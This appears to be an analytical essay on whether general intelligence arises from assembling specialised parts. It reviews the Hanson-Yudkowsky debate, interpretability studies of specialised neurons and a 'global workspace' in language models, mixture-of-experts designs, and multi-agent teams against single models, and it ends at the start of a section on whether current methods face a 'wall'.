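People who have reread the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about who was right, partly because its hundreds of pages contain few predictions that anyone could check without arguing over what they meant. The clearest one concerns Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common sense. Hanson thought it promising and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no understanding of anything outside mathematics and would not work. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since no leading AI system depends on it.

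Yudkowsky was much less accurate about computing power. He thought a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's if somebody knew how to write it. Nobody has proved that impossible, but AI did not develop that way. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. The following year, a convolutional network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers had used a familiar type of network, but made it larger than usual and trained it on two graphics cards. For about a decade afterwards, developers doubled the computation used in the largest training runs roughly every six months.

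Hanson was also right that AI researchers would settle on similar architectures and so be able to share improvements. Yudkowsky had thought that AI systems would differ too much for this. Transformers now handle text, images and speech, and a better way to train them on one usually helps with the others.

The importance of human knowledge is harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero did without it, but DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II began by imitating human players, and language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. The last two examples fit Hanson's view that an AI would need the knowledge civilisation has accumulated. However, he had expected people to enter much of it piece by piece, as Lenat's staff did. Language models learn it through a general procedure, which is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by a powerful architecture.

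They would probably still disagree about how many insights led to current language models. One can credit backpropagation, the transformer and a great deal of computation, or the hundreds of small improvements in data, hardware and training that made these work. The second description, Hanson's, seems more accurate about the daily work. But the improvements mostly went into one shared method, whereas his view of the brain as a toolbox would suggest an accumulation of separate tools for separate tasks.

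Yudkowsky's position was less like Sutton's than his enthusiasm for AlphaGo Zero implies. In 2002 he rejected the idea that intelligence has a single essence and described a mind made of many specialised subsystems. This is compatible with expecting a few deep insights, because they could be about which subsystems a mind needs and how they fit together. But he also dismissed the idea that people could get far by making simple neural networks larger, since he thought the designers would have to understand what they were building. He has since said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler architecture and more general abilities than even he had argued for. Its designers didn't need to work out which subsystems it should have.

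## Do trained networks develop specialised parts of their own?

Researchers saw specialised parts form during training in smaller networks before they looked for them in large language models. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained one network to recognise both faces and objects, and it separated into two subnetworks, one for faces and one for objects.

Han and colleagues looked for something similar in six large language models, with 24 to 123 billion weights. They gave the models 46 tasks in four domains:

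- language, such as choosing between "is" and "are"
- formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short computer program will print
- physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck will float
- social reasoning, such as how Wei feels after Ali shames him in front of the class

They chose these domains because each relies mainly on a different network in the human brain.

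### Finding the neurons that matter

Each task consists of *minimal pairs*, two nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". If a neuron (a single unit of the network) helps the model choose the verb, its output should differ between the two sentences, and changing that output should affect the choice. A method called *attribution patching* multiplies these two quantities:

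score = (output for "keys" − output for "key") × effect on the model's preference for "are" over "is"

Suppose a neuron's output is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of output raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron that responds to the plural but has no effect on the verb scores zero.

The largest model has about 2.5 million neurons of the kind Han and colleagues examined. Attribution patching uses backpropagation to estimate all their effects at once, which is much quicker than changing the neurons one at a time. The estimate can be wrong because a gradient describes only the effect of a small change.

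For each task, Han and colleagues added up every neuron's scores and kept the top 0.1%, which left between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then compared the lists for each pair of tasks, dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means the two tasks shared roughly 23% and 6% of their most important neurons, respectively.

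### What fails when the neurons are disrupted

To check that these neurons mattered, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and disrupted them while the model did a different task, setting each neuron to the output it would have had for the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, but only 2.5 when they weren't.

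| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Tasks | Points lost on other tasks in that domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to about 19 points, which is still a large effect. Language is the clearest case of a separate subsystem. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

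In one example, Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. It wrote fluently but reached the wrong conclusions when they disabled its physical reasoning neurons instead. Neurologists see a similar pattern in patients who lose language but can still reason.

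The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million weights. GPT-2 did well on language but failed almost all the reasoning tasks, usually because it gave the same answer to both problems in a pair. Its language neurons formed a distinct group, but its neurons for the three kinds of reasoning did not separate clearly. This suggests that the divisions in the larger models don't come simply from the choice of tasks. The GPT-2 results are less useful for explaining why the divisions form, because a model that can't solve a problem has no successful method for researchers to find. A series of models that gradually learned the tasks would be a better comparison.

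### How separate are the parts?

These groups of neurons are much less separate than the parts of a machine. All four domains use the same middle and later layers, though language also uses early ones. The separation is strongest among the highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. In one model, disrupting the top 5% for one domain lowered performance by 43 points in that domain and almost 17 in the others.

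The effect also depends on how the neurons are disrupted. Setting a neuron to its output for the other problem pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set each neuron to its average output in the same model, disrupting the physical reasoning neurons lowered performance by only 1.8 points on other physical tasks and 0.6 points in other domains. The difference between domains remained, but the model could evidently perform quite well without these neurons.

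Some of the overlap may come from shared vocabulary and similar questions. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, social tasks mention people and feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks have the same format. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by several measures of similarity in wording or meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, the best of these groupings scored 0.39, while grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. So vocabulary probably explains only part of the pattern.

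A deeper problem is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept, just as a few letters can spell many words. This is called *superposition*. Two tasks that share a neuron may therefore be using different combinations that both include it. A list of important neurons can overstate how much the tasks have in common, or miss a subsystem made up of thousands of neurons that each contribute only a little.

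Other researchers have found less clear divisions. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compared ten tasks in five models and found little overlap between the mechanisms for grammar and those for reasoning or recalling facts. But the mechanisms for different grammatical tasks also overlapped little, so there was no single language network like the brain's. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported that they could find neurons specialised for language, though their results for reasoning were mixed. These studies used different methods and tasks, so they don't refute Han and colleagues' results. But the number of parts researchers find clearly depends on how they look for them.

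Networks can also fail to reuse a part where a programmer would. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to do the same kind of addition on two separate pairs of numbers. The networks tended to learn addition twice, with mostly different weights for each pair, so training produced specialised parts but not an especially efficient set of them.

### A shared workspace

Specialised parts need some way to share their results. *Global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, is an account of how the brain does this. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly cut off from one another. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. According to the theory, people are conscious of whatever is in the workspace, at least in the sense that they can report it and reason with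 it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a transformer, each layer reads a long list of numbers, adds to it and passes it on. The list after the last layer determines the next token. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the list *h* at layer *ℓ* affects the final list, at the same point in the text and at later points, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

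*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer *ℓ*)

This connects each token in the model's vocabulary with a pattern in the list that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. The average matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the activity that a few of these patterns can describe. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

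One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unspoken step like this, replacing the step produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time.

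If the J-space is a workspace, many different processes should be able to use the same pattern. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. But across sixteen kinds of question, such replacements worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers made the change twice as strong. They worked well for countries and badly for numbers. Either the model does much of its work with small numbers outside the J-space, or the patterns for number words don't match the way it represents numbers.

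Some tasks barely depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then labelled the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

The model also has to track how many characters are in a line to know where to break it. This count did not appear in the J-space when the model was just writing, but it did when the researchers asked for it. In one passage, when they replaced the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties, the model reported a length of 65 instead of 46, but the line breaks did not change. Similarly, people can walk downstairs without thinking about their feet, but can attend to them if asked.

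Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each point in the text. With the heaviest suppression, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell less if the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

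### How far does the analogy go?

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of the theory that describes how brain cells could form a workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but list several differences between Claude and the brain. They expect the brain's workspace to have its own cells, with long fibres that reach distant areas, whereas in Claude the same neurons carry J-space patterns and everything else. Signals in the brain can also circulate and keep a thought going, but a transformer sends information through its layers only once per token. To continue a thought beyond that, it must use what it has already processed or written.

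In the brain, information seems to enter the workspace suddenly or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same happens in Claude by blending the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". The early layers represented the two countries roughly in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this similar to what happens in the brain, but they are unsure that the limits on Claude's workspace resemble those on a person's. About 25 patterns can be active in Claude's workspace at once, but many are related, such as "whale" and "ocean" after the word "shark". When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and just one or two in any single layer.

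The theory describes specialised processors that communicate through the workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules outside it. This is the most important gap for the question of specialised parts. Han and colleagues' groups of neurons are possible candidates for such modules, but they come from different models, and neither team traced how such groups might exchange information through a J-space.

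Anthropic was studying its own model, so outside checks are valuable. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who independently reproduced some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights. The results concern what the model can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it has experiences.

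It is striking that gradient descent produced even a partial workspace. People had to design the common formats that Cyc and Watson used, but Claude's developed during training, probably because it is useful to compute a result once and let many later processes read it.

### Models with built-in experts

Some language models do have designed divisions. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many of the layers contain several sub-networks called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. If the router chooses experts 2 and 5 for an input *x*, the output is

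*y* = *g*₂ · *E*₂(*x*) + *g*₅ · *E*₅(*x*)

where *E*₂ and *E*₅ are the two experts' outputs and *g*₂ and *g*₅ are weights that the router assigns. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them per token. It therefore uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights at a time. Developers mainly want the saving in computation. None of the six models in Han and colleagues' main study has built-in experts.

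Despite the name, designers don't usually assign each expert a subject such as law or biology. The router and the experts learn together, and designers generally add a penalty to stop the router from sending nearly everything to a few experts. Mixtral's developers found no obvious division by subject. The router sent text from biology and philosophy papers to the experts in much the same proportions, though it tended to send the indentation in computer code to the same experts each time. In 2022 a team at Google found experts that dealt mostly with punctuation, proper names or numbers. When the team trained a model on many languages, the experts did not specialise by language.

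Other models divide the work more by subject. OLMoE, a 2024 model with 64 smaller experts in each layer, used some of them much more for scientific papers or computer code than for other text. Its developers suggested that Mixtral's experts were less specialised because they may have started as copies of parts of an earlier model. So building a network with separate experts doesn't determine how they will specialise, and a network built without them may still develop specialised parts.

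Designers can also decide what the experts should do. Han and colleagues describe a 2026 project by AlKhamissi's group that trained experts to match divisions in the human brain. The models reasoned as well as before and were easier to interpret and steer. This is a good practical reason to design parts, though it doesn't show that the parts made the models more intelligent.

A network can also be built from many copies of one part. Kvalsund and Lepperød review networks that repeat a single small module with the same weights, but give each copy different inputs. In one project, each limb of a simulated robot had a copy of the same controller, and the controllers could also operate some bodies they had not trained on. The copies took on different roles depending on where they were and what signals they received, much as Mountcastle proposed for the columns of the cortex.

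### Did training need these parts?

Han and colleagues think that brains and language models separate their work for the same reason. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation independently, which biologists treat as evidence that it is useful. Similarly, if evolution and gradient descent both separate language from reasoning, the separation may help with the tasks themselves. Saving energy can't be the only reason, since nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons.

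The suggested benefit of specialisation is less interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require knowledge of grammar, the suspect's motives and how bullets travel, all at once. Using different neurons for each would keep the signals from mixing. It would also let the model learn more about bullets without damaging its grammar. This may partly explain why large networks have avoided the trouble that Papert expected.

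This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with bats and dolphins makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are not independent of human minds. The six models are also all transformers trained on similar material. Han and colleagues chose tasks to fit divisions already known from the brain, and nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks. Most importantly, two systems can share a feature that neither needs. In the simulations of evolving networks, tangled networks also got perfect scores. To show that separation is necessary, researchers would have to prevent it during training and see whether otherwise similar models did worse.

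For the aggregation argument, however, where the parts come from matters more than whether they are necessary. Training already seems able to produce at least some of them, so people may not have to assemble a mind's parts even if it needs many of them.

A defender can reply that training has produced only the parts that help predict text, and that general intelligence needs others. Two candidates are a body and a lasting memory of past events, both of which Dehaene and Naccache say Claude lacks. Researchers can test the second by adding such a memory to a model and seeing what it can then do.

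## Do systems made of many models and tools beat a single model?

A language model by itself can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and it keeps nothing after a conversation ends. Developers work around these limits with a harness, which is software that stores notes, runs searches and code for the model, and sometimes starts more copies of it. If intelligence comes from accumulating parts, such systems should do much better than the same model alone.

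### One task, several agents

The AI Engineer, in *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, gives the example of a request to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, of which there are 65. A single agent would look up the companies one after another, make a few hundred more searches to settle ambiguous names, and fill its context window twice before it finished. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system that divides up this kind of work.

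1. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context window, so that it won't lose the plan if the window fills up.
2. It starts several *subagents*, which are further copies of the model, and gives each a share of the work.
3. Each subagent calls tools. It writes a search request, ordinary software runs the search, and the subagent reads the results and decides what to look for next.
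4. The subagents send back short summaries. The lead agent combines them without having to read every page they read, and can start more subagents if something is missing.
5. A separate agent goes through the finished report and matches its claims to sources.

According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, a team like this did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research tests. The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the team's lead therefore probably came from using more tokens, and a single agent might also have done better with more.

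### Teams on an equal budget

A simple way to spend more on one model is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*. The model answers independently each time, so a team of models that can't beat this method on the same budget gains nothing from its discussions.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, analyses an experiment that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, which covered 14 combinations of model and test.

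| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Most common of five answers | 74.7% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |

Debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single answer. Taking the most common of the five answers the agents wrote before debating would have been about 3 points more accurate than debate and would have required much less computation.

Debate is expensive because the agents have to read one another's answers. If *K* agents answer in each of *T* rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest answers, the debate costs as much as

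*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) · *K*(*K* − 1) · *r*

separate answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in an ordinary prompt and answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, *k* is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. A fair rival to this debate would be a vote over 20 answers.

Discussion can also make a team less accurate, even when most of its agents start with the right answer. Suppose 75% of the agents start out right, and in each round 20% of those who are wrong switch to the right answer and 10% of those who are right switch to the wrong one. In the first round, the team gains 0.25 × 0.2 = 5 points and loses 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5 points, so its accuracy falls to 72.5%. With these rates, debate helps only if fewer than two thirds of the agents are right at the start. This is a simplification, because real agents probably change their minds more readily when more of the others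 disagree with them.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs by teams of agents. Mistakes in the first round were less of a problem than the agents' failure to correct errors or handle disagreement, and many failures appeared only after agents had seen one another's answers. Because they studied only failed runs, they couldn't measure how often discussion corrects a wrong answer.

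Other comparisons mostly favour the single model:

- Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found that teams averaged 3.2 points below a single answer and 4.2 points below repeated sampling or another baseline with a similar budget. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated sampling.
- *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both sides the same number of tokens for thinking. On questions that require combining several facts, single agents did as well as teams or better in three families of models.
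- *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team with the same number of model calls was ahead by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. With two to three times the computation, the team only tied, at 73.9% each.

This is roughly what to expect when every agent gets the same prompt, because no agent has information about the problem that the others lack. Discussion may still help them reason, but so may using the same tokens in any other way. Teams are more likely to help when each member has different evidence. For example, if three agents each hold a random 0 or 1 and have to say whether the total is odd, they need all three digits to do better than guessing. But agents also have to share their evidence and interpret it correctly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for four-choice questions among debating agents,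 the agents did worse than random guessing.

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six programs that automatically design teams of AI agents. These teams generally did worse than a vote over five answers from one model, even though they cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where teams built from the two strongest reasoning models did noticeably better.

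They then wrote a task that ought to suit a team. Each problem gives a month of share prices and several investors' trades, and asks who could first have reached a certain profit. The automatically designed teams still lost to voting. A team designed by experts did much better:

1. One agent turned the question into a structured list of investors and targets.
2. Ordinary code started a separate pair of agents for each investor. One agent found the relevant prices, and the other calculated which dates met the target.
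3. The code compared the dates and picked the winner.

For example, an investor who bought at $40 and wants a 10% profit needs a price of $44, and you can look for that price without knowing about the other investors. The experts understood this and built it into the design. Their success is good evidence that dividing work can help, but it depended on the experts recognising how to divide this task.

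### Which tasks suit a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The table gives average success rates for a single agent and two kinds of team. In one, independent agents work separately, and a program joins their results without comparing them. In the other, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks it.

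| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third considered the effect on operations. Independent agents gained about 20 points, compared with 28 for the coordinated team, so most of the improvement seems to have come from examining more aspects of the problem.

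Crafting tasks don't divide up among agents like this. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs added messages to a task that needed only three steps.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same limit on total steps, but coordinated teams used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and teams that also let the subagents talk to one another used about six times as many. The large gain in financial analysis therefore doesn't contradict the studies that held the budget equal. Each combination of model and team was also tested on only 20 software and 20 command-line tasks, so small differences in those rows may be due to chance.

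Teams of agents tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough because the formula behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. If it holds for newer models, teams will stop being useful for many of today's tasks, though people will presumably give them harder ones.

Many failures in multi-agent systems come from poor organisation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues, who ran seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and often found minimal gains. About 42% of the failures came from the system's design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from agents that made conflicting assumptions or didn't pass on information. In most of the rest, agents accepted bad work or finished too early. According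 to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri's team annotated over 1,600 runs and concluded that better prompts alone wouldn't fix these problems.

Adding agents also has diminishing returns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Total token use still rose with every agent added, so a customer paying for all the tokens may prefer a smaller team.

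A defender of the aggregation argument can object that most of these teams are copies of one model with different instructions, whereas Minsky's theory of mind called for agents that work in different ways. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) makes a similar complaint about mixture-of-experts models, whose experts all have the same structure, and proposes joining networks of different designs for vision, hearing, memory and control. The experiments therefore shouldn't be treated as a test of every possible aggregate. But Seol's system is still a proposal, and its designers would have to solve the same problems of communication and control.

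### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The clearest recent case of a harness making a difference involves one model and no team. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation created ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. Players see a grid of coloured squares and have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. For each completed level, the score is

(actions in the human baseline / actions the AI took)²

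with a cap just above the human level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% for that level. A total of 60% doesn't mean that the AI solved 60% of the games, since it may have solved more of them inefficiently.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differed mainly in what they let Astra remember. With the Standard harness, Astra had to write down anything it needed for later turns. The Provider Adapter also preserved the private reasoning Astra had produced before each action, and it replaced older material with a shorter version when the conversation grew too long, a process called *compaction*.

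| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% for about $26,000 | 98.6% for about $17,000 |
| high | 54.8% for about $41,000 | 99.9% for about $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% for about $38,000 | 98.0% for about $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% for about $50,000 | 96.7% for about $23,000 |

Astra did far better with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, probably because Astra didn't have to work out the same game repeatedly.

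OpenAI had already complained in July that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted older messages instead of dropping them, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as much output.

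ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports their results separately.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI is selling a model. It notes that many people, including its own reporters, had compared this score with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. TNW also quotes two Stanford researchers who use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. This criticism applies less to the ARC-AGI-3 result, because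 ARC Prize ran both versions itself and published all the settings.

OpenAI has the better argument about what Astra can do, because the people who set the human baseline could remember their thoughts between moves, and any developer can use the features in the adapter. ARC Prize's Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, and it shows that Astra was still not very good at deciding which notes to keep.

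The result gives the aggregation argument mixed support. Adding a missing part, memory, made a large difference, but that part was simple and general, and contained no knowledge of the games. Replacing Sol with Astra under the Standard harness added about 55 points, more than the 37 gained by then giving Astra the better memory.

### Tools that the model makes for itself

Some harnesses let a model write and run programs. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra made these specialised parts as it needed them, using a place to run code that people had supplied.

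Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar success for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. The model could search a log of its earlier moves and write programs to analyse them. It wrote 734 such programs across 25 games. This is the developers' own result, apparently on the public games, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Karten's *Continual Harness* goes further by letting the model improve the harness through saving skills, starting subagents and rewriting its own instructions.

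Harnesses with more human design can be less dependable. Before ARC-AGI-3's release, researchers at Duke University built one while looking at a few of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on another game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model still scored 0% on yet another. A designer can easily build in assumptions that hold only for some games.

### How long does the advantage last?

Systems that combine models and tools have repeatedly taken the lead on difficult tests and then lost it to a newer model. One such test is ARC-AGI-2, which shows a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another and asks the solver to apply the same rule to a new grid. In early February 2026, Johan Land's system led with 72.9%, using GPT-5.2 and combining several ways of approaching each puzzle. Days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%.

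A single model also scored higher than an earlier assembled system on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Google's AI co-mathematician, the assembled system, had 48% in May, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Astra's score was on a corrected set of problems. The corrections may explain some of the difference, because a faulty answer key can mark a correct solution wrong.

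These newer leaders weren't necessarily single models. Google describes Deep Think as exploring several hypotheses in parallel, which resembles what teams of models do. ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-2 without giving them an agent harness or tools, but it can't see everything a company runs behind its own interface, so what it tests as one model may combine several processes.

Useful ideas also move from harnesses into models. In 2022, researchers at Google got better answers by prompting models with examples of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI later trained its models to reason this way and released o1 in 2024. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas in today's harnesses to move into models too, and compaction has already become a standard feature that developers can turn on. A harness may lose its advantage because the next model can do the same things without it.

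A better model can outperform an elaborate team of older ones. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that GPT-5 with simple voting reliably beat the most sophisticated teams of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, while using less than half as many tokens. But people can put the better model in a harness too, so at any given time the strongest system for a long task will probably be a recent model with good memory and tools, even if each harness soon becomes unnecessary.

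### General intelligence as a collection of services

Some researchers think general intelligence may first appear in a collection of systems, none of which is general by itself. The engineer Eric Drexler set out this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) under the name *comprehensive AI services*. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, each with a limited task and budget. When no existing service could do what somebody needed, other services could develop a new one. Drexler argued that this could automate nearly any kind of work, including AI research, without relying on a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

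In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they called "patchwork AGI". Their argument is partly economic. Using the most capable model for every small job is wasteful, so people will build cheaper specialists, and agents will learn to delegate to them. A network of such agents could do things that none of its members can do alone.

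The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2019 that some work is hard to divide into limited tasks, such as running a company, which requires keeping many goals and circumstances in mind at once. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued earlier that systems that choose their own actions will outperform tools that only answer requests, because such systems can decide what to look up and what to compute. Recent history also counts against a strong version of Drexler's view, since one language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. Many services that look separate to customers are the same model with different instructions.

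Kim and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Financial analysis split neatly into services, but performance on crafting fell sharply when the work was divided. A collection could avoid this by giving the crafting to one agent, and in principle it never has to do worse than its best member. But it needs a way to recognise which jobs to divide. Kim and colleagues' formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, against 20% for guessing, but those cases came from the same six sets of tasks as the data used to fit it. A generally intelligent collection would have to make this choice for tasks that nobody had measured.

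## Are current methods heading for a brick wall?

The aggregation argument ends with a forecast that methods lacking the parts of a mind will hit a wall, however much anyone spends on them. People have forecast a wall for neural networks many times, but they have used "wall" to mean at least four different things, so it is hard to say who was right.

| Kind of wall | What it means | What would show it |
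|---|---|---|
| Limit in principle | The method can't do some task at any size | A proof, or a failure that persists while models grow thousands of times larger |
| Diminishing returns | Progress continues, but each improvement costs much more than the last | Fast-growing spending with shrinking gains on tasks people care about |
| Missing component | The method stalls until somebody adds a particular part | A stall on certain tasks that ends when developers add the part |
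| Exhausted resources | A larger model would be better, but there isn't enough data, power or money to train it | Developers who want to train larger models and can't |

Minsky and Papert's parity theorem sets a limit in principle on perceptrons with small detectors. François Chollet, who created the first ARC-AGI test, makes a similar claim about today's networks in *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data and then frozen, which can retrieve and blend patterns from its training but cannot write a new program for a new situation. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, apparently because a trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the internet. Chollet argues that models have grown by four or five orders of magnitude without any progress on this weakness,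 because it is inherent in curve fitting.

Part of this is right. A single pass through a network's layers has a fixed number of steps, too few to carry digits through arbitrarily long sums. But a model that writes out its working can use many passes. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with Chollet's further claim that a language model is "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. His point about frozen weights still holds, since Astra needed a harness to remember what it had worked out.

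The scaling laws already imply diminishing returns in a model's loss. Whether this is a wall depends on what the smaller improvements are worth and what they cost.

### What Marcus predicted in 2022

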